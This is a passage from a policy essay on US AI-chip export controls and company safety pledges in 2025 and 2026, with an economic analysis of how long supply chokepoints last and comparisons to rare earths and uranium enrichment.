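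BIS also struggled to agree on a replacement. In late February 2026 Commerce sent a draft to other departments for comment, but in March its entry disappeared from the government's tracking system without explanation. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes the draft's terms. Orders of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would have received quick approval. Buyers of larger quantities would have had to disclose their business and admit American inspectors. An organisation with 200,000 or more of the chips in one country would have needed an agreement between governments and had to invest in American AI infrastructure. Licences for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had reportedly already required a dollar of investment in the United States for each dollar they spent at home.

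An inspector can help prevent diversion to China, but investment in American data centres does not, so the investment condition clearly shows a holder using its control for another purpose. An American official told Reuters that the draft was at an early stage and was not settled policy.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 limits. Its TPP is about 2,400, less than a sixth of the H100's, but its fast memory makes it useful for inference. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell even this chip to China. Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report On DeepSeek* (2025) identifies this as the first such restriction under the Trump administration.

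Three months later the administration lifted it, along with a similar restriction on AMD's MI308. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the sales were part of negotiations with China over rare-earth magnets, Reuters reported. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from the sales.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected to the reversal. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports his argument that the H20 should be compared with the best chip China can make in large numbers rather than with the best American one. By that standard, he thought the H20 was far too good to sell to China. He wanted limits that would change as Chinese chips improved. His committee could not restore the ban, though it could ask the Commerce Department for a briefing.

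The H20 case also shows that a holder's permission does not guarantee a sale. After Washington allowed sales of the chip, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it for the Chinese government's own reasons.

BIS loosened another control in November 2025. A rule of 29 September had extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed firms, to stop them from buying through subsidiaries. The rule had applied for about six weeks when BIS suspended it for a year, following trade talks with China, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025).

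### The H200 licences

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. BIS put the policy into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. Until then, officials had presumed they would refuse a licence. Under the new rule, they would review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

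These limits fit the H200, which has a TPP of about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so the presumption of refusal still applies to it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security attached several conditions:

- Sales to China must not delay any order from a customer in the United States or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
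- Shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the country.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list remote users from China and other named countries.

The first three are fairly easy to check because they concern events in the United States or at a supplier, but the last depends on what happens inside a Chinese data centre. *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Chairman Mast Lead Letter*, a letter about chipmaking equipment from the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, explains that American inspectors need advance permission from the Chinese authorities, may wait months for it and work under the escort of Chinese security staff. Inspectors would face the same difficulty with chips, because a laboratory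 test before export can confirm a processor's speed but not how it is later used.

Under the rule, BIS kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' sites outside China, so Alibaba could get H200s more easily for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia. At the time, Alibaba could still rent the same chips in Malaysia from another company.

The US government was to receive 25% of the revenue. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control law forbids fees for licence applications, so the administration collected the money as a tariff when the chips entered the United States on their way to China. The testing requirement meant that the chips had to take this route.

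Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that the sales contradicted the export control law, which sets a policy of restricting goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential. They noted that the Justice Department had recently called such chips "integral to modern military applications", according to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*. The Commerce Department pointed to its conditions on supply, customer screening and testing, Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reported. The law's policy guides Commerce but lets it decide which goods are significant.

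### How many chips the government approved

Outsiders learned the scale of the approvals only in November 2026. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used the committee's right to licensing information to publish figures for December 2025 through May 2026. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs to China, and the Commerce Department had approved 879,000, about a quarter. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments* relays the figures from Reuters.

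The committee named four of the buyers: Tencent with 150,000 chips, Alibaba with 75,000, Baidu with 43,000 and the carmaker BYD with 4,000. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former American official, called that share astonishing and doubted that Commerce had seriously reviewed the security risks, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

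Delivering every approved chip would have raised China's total by nearly a third, adding at least 879,000 H100-equivalents to the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimated. That addition would have been almost twice ChinaTalk's estimate of all the foreign chips China had bought legally. Because sales to China were limited to half of American sales, Nvidia and AMD would have had to ship about 1.76 million of the same chips to American customers.

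Deliveries were much smaller, though nobody has published a total. Reuters reported in May 2026 that about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy the H200 and none had received any. In July Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia later said it had stopped sending H200s to China. The 879,000 figure therefore shows what the government was willing to allow but little about how much compute China gained.

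The delay in publication matters to anyone who relies on a holder to refuse access. Other governments could read the relaxed rule in January 2026, but they could not tell how many chips BIS would approve under it until a committee chairman from the president's own party chose to publish the number.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS released its next major rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication in the Federal Register on 19 November. Five countries now need licences: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule limits remote access by companies from China and other embargoed countries to 12 million TPP worldwide, equivalent to about 750 H100s.

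Neither Congress nor BIS seems to have been the main force behind the text. In its announcement, BIS attributed it to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the text. The administration was also under pressure over Megaspeed and smuggled chips.

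WilmerHale doubts that the law allows everything in the rule. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power is a service and falls outside export regulations, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which Congress had not passed. A company could argue in court that BIS had exceeded its powers, despite the restrictions on ordinary lawsuits.

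The new rule is stricter than the Biden administration's abandoned worldwide rule in one respect, because the old rule would have let a small buyer receive more than twice as much computing power without a licence. But the new rule exempts data centres that provide computing only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop. Officials will review other applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so they can approve large-scale rentals without changing the rule.

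Existing operators have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Public comments close on 19 January, and BIS may change the rule in response. Washington may also impose stricter controls. According to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said it would do so if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. China's commerce ministry objected to the new rule the day after its release, saying it interfered with normal trade.

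### What Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese suppliers did

The Netherlands and Japan never fully matched the American controls, even when those controls were strictest. According to Asia Financial's *China Bought $40bn Advanced Chip Tools Despite Curbs*, a House committee found that Chinese companies bought $38 billion of equipment in 2024 from the five leading toolmakers (ASML, Tokyo Electron and three American firms). That was 66% more than in 2022, and China accounted for almost 39% of the toolmakers' revenue. The committee found no illegal sales. Washington had barred American companies from supplying certain Chinese factories, but Dutch and Japanese rules still allowed some sales to those factories.

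The United States used rewards as well as pressure to close the gap. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes the December 2024 exemptions as one such reward. The same package blacklisted 140 more organisations. In April 2025, the Dutch government extended its licensing to more measuring and inspection equipment. American lawmakers were still looking for a way to align the three countries' rules a year later, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's announcement *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026).

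The Dutch ban on sending EUV machines to China stayed in place through all the American reversals. The ban made it harder for China to produce its own advanced chips, but it could not stop China from buying H200s, because the machines that print them were already in Taiwan.

TSMC followed Washington's lead more closely. In October 2024, after analysts found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei AI processor, TSMC stopped supplying the customer that had ordered the chip and reported the matter to the American government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which makes factories and packaging plants presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, for instance by proving that an approved company designed it. The rule stayed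 in force after the change of president, and in November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption.

When the United States loosened its export policy on Nvidia's H200, TSMC had no obvious point at which to object. The licences covered exports from the United States, so finished chips would leave Taiwan as ordinary shipments to America before going on to China. Taiwan could have demanded a promise from Nvidia about the final buyer, but that would have meant opposing the United States, its main military protector, to preserve earlier US policy. Suppliers of other inputs could not easily refuse the final buyer either, and none tried.

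### Ordinary policy or defection

Elected governments change policy, and not every change should be called a defection. The argument against calling a change a defection is strongest for the worldwide licensing rule. Nobody had been required to comply with it, so no country had come to depend on it. The incoming president had won an election, the industry had objected publicly, and controls on China remained. Mondaq's analysis concludes that the change was a new strategy rather than a broad retreat from AI export controls.

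A similar defence exists for the H20 and H200. Export controls always involve a judgement about where to draw the line, and faster chips remained off limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, supporters of sales say that they help American companies compete and may keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Opponents reply that the chips fill a gap in China's supply, and that China will pursue self-reliance whatever Washington sells. A government could honestly accept either view and still want to keep its lead in AI.

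The payments and the trade talks are harder to defend in this way. A 25% charge does not make a chip safer to sell or compensate the countries that the sale might endanger. The administration also allowed H20 sales in exchange for progress on magnets, and suspended the rule on subsidiaries after trade talks. Rare earths have security uses too, so the exchange may have been sensible for the United States. But the Dutch and Japanese governments had restricted their companies' sales to slow China's progress in chips, and they had no say in what Washington accepted in return.

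It is less clear whether they had a right to a say. The three governments coordinated their controls without a public treaty, so the United States had no such treaty to break. A treaty with a stated purpose would at least have made that right easier to judge.

The revocation of Executive Order 14110 was an ordinary policy choice, but for anyone who relied on the reports the order required, the result was the same as a defection. Both labels can apply because "defection" refers to what happens to a scheme and "policy choice" to why it happened.

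### Company promises

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or deployment if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced that pledge with published safety plans and regular risk reports. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

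A reasonable argument for the new condition is that if one developer stops and the others continue, companies that may be less careful will lead the field. But a pause hurts a company most when it has competitors, so that is also when outsiders most need a binding promise. Anthropic's leadership could make the change without a regulator's consent. Its cloud suppliers, Amazon and Google, could in theory have withheld compute until it restored the pledge, but both are investors in Anthropic and have no evident reason to.

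In September 2025 Microsoft said it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The *Guardian* had reported in August, with two Israeli publications, that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. A review that Microsoft announced in May had found no evidence that the military had used the company's technology to harm people, but Microsoft said a second review had found evidence supporting parts of the report. The company continued to provide other services to the Israeli government.

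In Microsoft's view this was enforcement of its terms, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians, but it also meant that a single company had withdrawn a customer's access without a court order. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the August report and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft could refuse to take part in the surveillance but could not prevent it, because it was not a dominant holder. Enforcement also depended heavily on journalists, since Microsoft said that it had not looked at the customer's data.

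On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, each company is to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the matter. The president called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and a company that ignores it risks embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure.

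The signatories include Nvidia and several of its largest customers, so they control much of the compute that a stricter scheme could use. But nothing in the accord makes access to chips depend on a good audit. Two months is too short to tell whether the companies will keep to the accord. Any of them can leave without asking the others, and the government that oversees the accord can lose interest in it, as it did in the reporting duty.

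### Laws that do not depend on chips

The European Union has kept some parts of its AI Act, which relies on fines and market access, and delayed others. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, with additional duties for models trained using more than 10^25 operations. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the first of those rules were due to apply. It postponed them to December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. It also added bans on AI-generated child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

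The European Parliament and the member governments took about eight months to agree on the amendment. During that time, companies and citizens could follow the proposal and object to it, and most of the Act remained. President Trump ended the American reporting duty in a day. The comparison shows that when several bodies must agree, a change of mind tends to produce a delay rather than a repeal. It does not show that Europe's lawmakers are more committed to regulation, since they also gave way to complaints about its cost.

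American state laws have also outlasted attempts to remove them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the revoked executive order. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a federal moratorium on state AI laws. In December President Trump, who had no power to revoke these laws himself, ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

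These laws may survive partly because they require less. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. The developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California could therefore make Anthropic explain why it dropped its pause pledge, but could not make it keep the pledge. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 also rely on state law rather than control of chips. Both are too new to judge how well they hold up.

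## How long a chokepoint lasts once it is used

Each time a holder refuses to supply an input, it gives customers a reason to look for another source, so it can lose its power over the input even if it never relents. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, call an input strategic if an adversary could cut off its supply and few substitutes exist. They class nitrates, which armies needed for explosives, as strategic only from about 1914 to 1918. Britain's naval blockade stopped Germany from importing nitrates from Chile, the world's main supplier. By 1915 German factories were making them from ammonia, which chemists had recently learned to produce using nitrogen from the air, and Germany fought for another three years.

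The blockade failed to stop German explosives production because the substitute arrived before the shortage became decisive. Chips, minerals and nuclear fuel differ in how quickly a cutoff causes harm and in how long it takes to replace the lost supply.

### Market share and power

Albert Hirschman devised his index of concentration in 1945 to study how states gain political power over their trading partners. But a large market share does not always give a supplier much power, and a trade surplus is an even weaker sign of it. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) measures power by the damage countries can do to each other through the trade network. The trade balance between two countries typically adds only about a thousandth to the variation in power that its regressions explain.

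An input's share of a product's cost determines how its supplier can threaten customers. Gallium makes up so little of a chip's cost that its price hardly matters, so, as Akimitsu argues, its supplier can do serious harm only by refusing to sell. High-bandwidth memory makes up much more of an AI chip's cost. If its share were 30%, tripling the memory price would make the chip 60% more expensive, so memory makers can hurt a customer just by raising prices.

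How much a refusal hurts depends on how well the buyer can switch to other suppliers. Let w be the share of its spending on an input that goes to the suppliers who refuse. Let s be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the buyer can use other suppliers' products instead. If s is 3, a 1% rise in one supplier's relative price makes buyers reduce its quantity, relative to the others', by about 3%. In the standard model that trade economists use, a buyer that depends on this input and keeps spending the same amount can still produce

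remaining output = (1 − w)^(1/(s − 1))

as a fraction of its former output, provided that s is above 1. The formula comes from the way the model averages prices. The average price, raised to the power 1 − s, is a sum in which each supplier's part is proportional to its share of spending. Removing the suppliers that refuse leaves 1 − w of the sum. The average price therefore rises by a factor of (1/(1 − w))^(1/(s − 1)), and the same money buys correspondingly less. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, build their measure of a state's power on this price rise. They set s at 1.78 for financial services, which are hard to replace, and at 6 for goods.

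| Share of spending lost | Output lost if s = 1.78 | Output lost if s = 3 | Output lost if s = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 29% | 13% |
| 85% | 91% | 61% | 32% |
| 90% | 95% | 68% | 37% |
| 95% | 98% | 78% | 45% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 90% | 60% |

Even a small alternative supplier makes a large difference. With s at 3, if the alternative grows from 1% to 10% of the buyer's spending, the output that would survive a cutoff rises from 10% to 32%. A further rise to 19% of spending would add only 12 points of output. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) applies this to American officials who take comfort in how little of the world's financial services China provides. It calls their reasoning "correct about market shares but wrong about power", because a Chinese alternative with a tenth of the market would let a medium-sized country resist much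 of the pressure.

The formula gives the loss in the medium run, after the buyer has had time to rearrange its production, so the loss just after a cutoff is larger. It also assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell more at their old prices. That may be realistic for a small country, but not for a buyer as large as China, whose own chipmakers cannot meet the demand.

### Why coercion leads to substitutes

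Clayton and colleagues model a dominant state that threatens to cut foreign firms off unless they comply with its demands. A firm complies if doing so would hurt it less than losing access. Its government can anticipate the demand and reduce it in advance by subsidising a domestic alternative or limiting the use of the foreign product. The alternative may be worse than the foreign product, but it weakens the threat because the firm would lose less if it were cut off.

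The model's main example is payment systems, which become more useful as more banks join. A country that leaves therefore makes the system slightly worse for everyone who stays, but has no reason to take that into account. In the simplest version of the model, every country leaves completely, and all of them are worse off than if there had been neither coercion nor defences against it. The dominant state can do better by committing to modest demands. It gives up some of what it could extract from each country, but more countries stay in its system.

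A dominant state can also discourage alternatives by selling good products at low prices, which leaves foreign firms little reason to develop their own. Supporters of selling Nvidia's H20 and H200 to China made a similar argument. This strategy works only if the other government lets its companies become dependent, and Chinese regulators discouraged domestic companies from buying the H20.

Some evidence fits the theory. After taking Crimea in 2014, Russia expanded its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues say this helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 did less damage than many expected. Russia's continued income from oil and gas also limited the damage. The economists also used language models to analyze companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms had responded to the American chip controls by spending more on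 research and development at home.

The theory fits chip controls imperfectly, because it treats a cutoff as a threat that the target can avoid by complying. Chinese companies could do little to make Washington lift its controls, so they had more reason to develop substitutes than a firm that could have complied. The model also has only one coercing state, whereas the United States and China coerce each other. Clayton and colleagues leave that case to later research.

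### Falling behind with the same chips

A country that owns its chips can keep using them after a cutoff, but it falls behind as others add to theirs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of 29 October 2026 reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Epoch AI puts growth in 2023 higher, at roughly sixfold a year.

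The figure describes new deliveries, not the total stock. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so it doubled in about seven and a half months. If deliveries continue to double every nine months, the stock will eventually do so as well, since older chips will make up less and less of it. With a nine-month doubling time, a country's share t months after a cutoff is

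share = m + (f − m) × 2^(−t/9)

Here f is its share at the start and m is the share of the world's new compute it can still obtain, for instance from its own factories. The table starts from 10%, Epoch AI's estimate for China.

| Months after the cutoff | No new chips | 1% of new compute | 5% of new compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 9 | 5% | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| 18 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
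| 27 | 1.3% | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| 36 | 0.6% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

A country that gets no new chips loses half its share of the world's compute in nine months and more than nine tenths in three years. Building an advanced chip factory and getting it working well takes much longer, so on these figures denial hurts long before a new industry can replace the imports. If the country already has factories, its share settles at the proportion of the world's new compute they can produce.

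The calculation leaves out chips that break down, and it applies only to chips the country possesses. More than a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate for China comes from chips rented abroad, which Chinese developers could lose at once. The country's loss is also only relative to other countries, because better training methods let the same chips train more capable models each year.

### What China can make for itself

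Chinese customers have moved quickly to domestic chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, while Nvidia's chief executive said his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. DeepSeek designed its V4 model, released in April, to run on Huawei's Ascend chips and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access. Alibaba and Tencent offered V4 within hours of its release.

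Software has been one of the main obstacles to switching to Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for these chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training where they can get them. Inference, or running a finished model, is easier to move to a new chip than training is. Experts told the state newspaper Global Times that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips could already handle many inference tasks. The newspaper has an interest in making the American controls look ineffective, but one of the experts also said that the most advanced lithography machines remained a bottleneck.

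Production has grown more slowly than demand. SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, makes Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950PR, without EUV machines. It uses older equipment to print a fine pattern in several passes. Each pass adds cost and another chance of a defect, and SMIC gets far fewer working chips from a wafer than TSMC does. Huawei's target was about 750,000 of these chips in 2026, which Tom's Hardware expected to be too few to meet demand. SMIC plans to raise its production of 7- and 5-nanometre chips fivefold within two years, to 100,000 wafers a month.

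Memory is an even tighter limit. In late November 2026 no Chinese company could yet make high-bandwidth memory in volume, even though China has a successful memory industry. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, had 9.5% of world revenue from that kind of memory in the second quarter, which placed it fourth. CXMT was reportedly doing trial runs of one type of high-bandwidth memory. Huawei says it has designed its own but does not say who makes it.

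The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024. Since then, Chinese chipmakers have increasingly bought it on the grey market, often at several times the price paid elsewhere, according to Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio* (2026), citing Reuters. The price of an Ascend 950PR card rose during 2026 from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000 (around $12,000), and Huawei raised the price of its next model by 20% to 50% within two months. A worldwide memory shortage also contributed. The increases show that the remaining suppliers could not expand at their old prices, which is why the substitution formula understates China's loss.

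Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period, because Huawei is limited to older manufacturing processes. Together, these ratios imply an overall gap of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. Even after solving much of its memory problem, China would still produce very little compute compared with Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar view and uses it to argue for keeping the controls. It calculates that if Washington had allowed China to buy three million H200s in 2026, they would have provided more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

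These figures look low beside ChinaTalk's estimate that China had made chips equal to 904,000 H100s, or roughly 4.5% of the AI compute sold by the leading designers. Foreign memory that Chinese companies bought before the December 2024 restriction probably explains part of the difference. If Huawei's future output is as small as Epoch AI expects, the 1% column of the table above is a better guide to China's position after a complete cutoff than the 5% column, although other Chinese designers would add some compute.

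Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) illustrates how much more electricity the older chips use. The data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, and its computers need 170 megawatts, compared with about 100 for H100 machines with the same computing power. China has abundant electricity to make up for inefficient chips, but growth is still slow. Epoch AI projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, an increase of about three quarters, while the world's stock would more than triple.

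The lithography chokepoint has lasted longest. In December 2025, six years after the Dutch government first withheld EUV machines from China, Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, the chokepoint will have lasted about a decade after the first refusal, even with a wealthy state working hard to remove it.

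### Rare earths and gallium

China held the chokepoint in a similar dispute in 2010, when it mined about 97% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts. That year it cut its export quota by about 40%. In September, after Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near disputed islands, shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months, though China denied ordering an embargo.

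Prices of some rare earths rose more than tenfold by mid-2011. Japan financed the Australian mining company Lynas, an American company reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California, and manufacturers found ways to use less rare earth material. By 2013 prices had fallen most of the way back. China dropped its quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, and the owner of Mountain Pass went bankrupt the same year.

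The alternatives only partly survived. Akimitsu puts China's share of rare-earth mining at 69% in 2025, well below its 2010 level, but its share of processing was still 90%. With s at 3 (chosen only for illustration), losing a supplier with 97% of the market would cut buyers' output by about 83%, and losing one with 69% would cut it by about 44%. That large gain in mining does little for a magnet maker that still depends on Chinese processing. Manufacturers now use nearly 30% less rare earth per unit than in 2010, mostly by putting less in each magnet, because a magnet without any has about a tenth of the strength.

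In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them. The European price of dysprosium, one of the seven, roughly tripled within a month. Within about two months, carmakers or their suppliers in the United States, Europe and Japan had stopped some production lines. The chokepoint still worked fifteen years after the first warning. As the theory of coercion predicts, targets had wanted alternatives, but private companies could not keep them going when prices fell. In July 2025 the American government tried to fix this by guaranteeing the new owner of Mountain Pass at least $110 a kilogram for its main product for ten years. It also bought a stake in the company.

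China extended its licensing in October 2025 to more rare earths and to some foreign products that contained Chinese material. In November it suspended the extension for a year as part of a trade truce with the United States. The suspension did not cover the April licences.

China's controls on gallium have followed a similar course, with less visible damage. China began requiring export licences in August 2023 and banned sales to the United States in December 2024. The price outside China more than doubled, but this had little effect on the cost of a chip. As part of the truce, China suspended the ban until 27 November 2026 but continued to require licences and to refuse exports to American military users.

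Replacing Chinese gallium should be fairly easy without new mines, because existing alumina and zinc plants could recover about five times what the world now produces, according to research that Akimitsu cites. Yet China's share rose to 99% by 2025, after the controls had begun, as the last producers elsewhere stopped. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan had stopped production earlier because they could not match Chinese prices. A plant that Alcoa planned in Western Australia, with support from the American, Australian and Japanese governments, would make 100 tonnes a year, or 11% of world production in 2025. That would help considerably, because the first tenth of an alternative supply weakens a threat the most.

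### Uranium enrichment after 1974

Nuclear fuel has a longer history of this kind, which shows what happened to the rules when the dominant supplier lost its position. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the type that splits easily. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. Enrichment plants raise the proportion, and a plant that can make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. Until the early 1970s, the United States did nearly all the enrichment for power reactors outside the communist countries. This was an access scheme, in which customers got American fuel in return for promising to use it peacefully and accepting inspections, increasingly by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

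In July 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing new contracts to enrich uranium because it had already promised all the capacity of its plants. The government had hoped that private companies would build the next plant and had not funded one itself. Although the commission was not punishing anyone, foreign utilities that were planning reactors learned that their only large supplier could stop taking orders without consulting them.

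Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had already agreed in 1970 to develop enrichment together, through a company called Urenco. France had founded Eurodif with several partners in 1973, and the Soviet Union was starting to sell enrichment to Western Europe. The American decision sent customers to these suppliers and strengthened the case for building plants. Eurodif's plant opened in 1979 and reached full capacity in 1982. By the mid-1980s the United States had lost roughly half the market. The shortage the commission had feared never came, because electricity companies cancelled many of their reactors.

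The United States eventually came to depend on foreign suppliers itself. The last of its old enrichment plants closed in 2013, and for years Russia supplied about a quarter of the enriched uranium for American reactors. Congress banned those imports in 2024 but allowed exemptions until the end of 2027, because the reactors had too few other sources.

The rules on peaceful use outlasted the American monopoly. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States could no longer tighten the terms of nuclear trade alone, because customers could buy from other countries. In 1975 it began meeting in London with six other suppliers, including France and the Soviet Union. The group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published common conditions for exports in 1978. France cancelled planned sales of plutonium-extraction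 plants to South Korea and Pakistan, though West Germany went ahead with a sale of enrichment technology to Brazil.

A 1978 American law required customers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India refused, so the United States stopped supplying fuel for its reactors at Tarapur. France took over in the early 1980s, and inspections at Tarapur continued, but India still refused to open all its facilities. The stricter American condition failed because France did not require it. In 1992 the whole Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the condition, so an importer that refused it could no longer simply turn to another member.

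The United States had done the most to create the group, and it also requested the group's largest exception. After reaching a nuclear agreement with India in 2005, it asked the group to exempt India from the 1992 condition. The group's 45 members decided by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked the exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest but gave way in September 2008. India put its civilian reactors under inspection and kept its weapons. The condition still applied to other countries, but it became harder to defend. China sold Pakistan more reactors soon afterwards and said that an older agreement covered them.

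Most of the system survived, partly because the new suppliers also wanted to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and the treaty that created Urenco required safeguards. It also helped that importing states had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to accept IAEA inspections, no matter who sold them fuel. But more suppliers meant more places where secrets could leak. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, took designs for its centrifuges to Pakistan in 1975. Pakistan used them to make material for bombs, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

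### Where the comparison with compute fails

Inspectors can distinguish reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring how far the uranium has been enriched. No similar measurement separates safe chips from dangerous ones, because the same processor can run a customer-service chatbot or train a dangerous model. The amount of uranium in a bomb has also changed little in decades, while the compute needed for a given AI capability falls several-fold each year.

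Reactor operators replace about a third of their fuel every year or two, which gives a supplier regular opportunities to enforce its conditions. Chips work for years without the supplier's help, but an owner who can't buy more falls behind as the rest of the world's stock grows. Europe could wait five years for Eurodif's plant without falling far behind, because reactors and enrichment were changing slowly. If the world's stock of AI compute doubled every nine months, it would grow about a hundredfold in five years.

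The identity of the new supplier may matter most. Urenco and Eurodif belonged mainly to American allies, but the country most likely to become a second source of advanced chips is China, the main target of the current controls. China has no reason to help enforce limits on itself. It might still agree to keep chips or dangerous capabilities from terrorists and smaller states, much as the Soviet Union joined the other nuclear suppliers in London in 1975, during the Cold War.

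## Designs meant to outlast a defecting holder

The rules on nuclear trade outlasted the American monopoly because they did not depend on American support alone. Proposals for AI would likewise support the rules through statutes, joint decisions, the chips themselves, or compute that the dominant holder does not own. A design has to keep working if the holder stops enforcing the rules, exempts itself, or uses its control for another purpose.

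### Controls written into statute

A president can drop an executive rule alone but needs Congress to repeal a statute. In early December 2026, Congress was close to adding three chip bills to the annual defence authorisation act. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that the bills had won approval from the last lawmaker they needed. Congress still had to pass the act, which it has done every year for half a century.

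| Bill | Main effect | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Blocks sales of the most advanced chips to China and limits remote access to them | Cleared for the defence act |
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to check where exported AI chips are | Cleared for the defence act |
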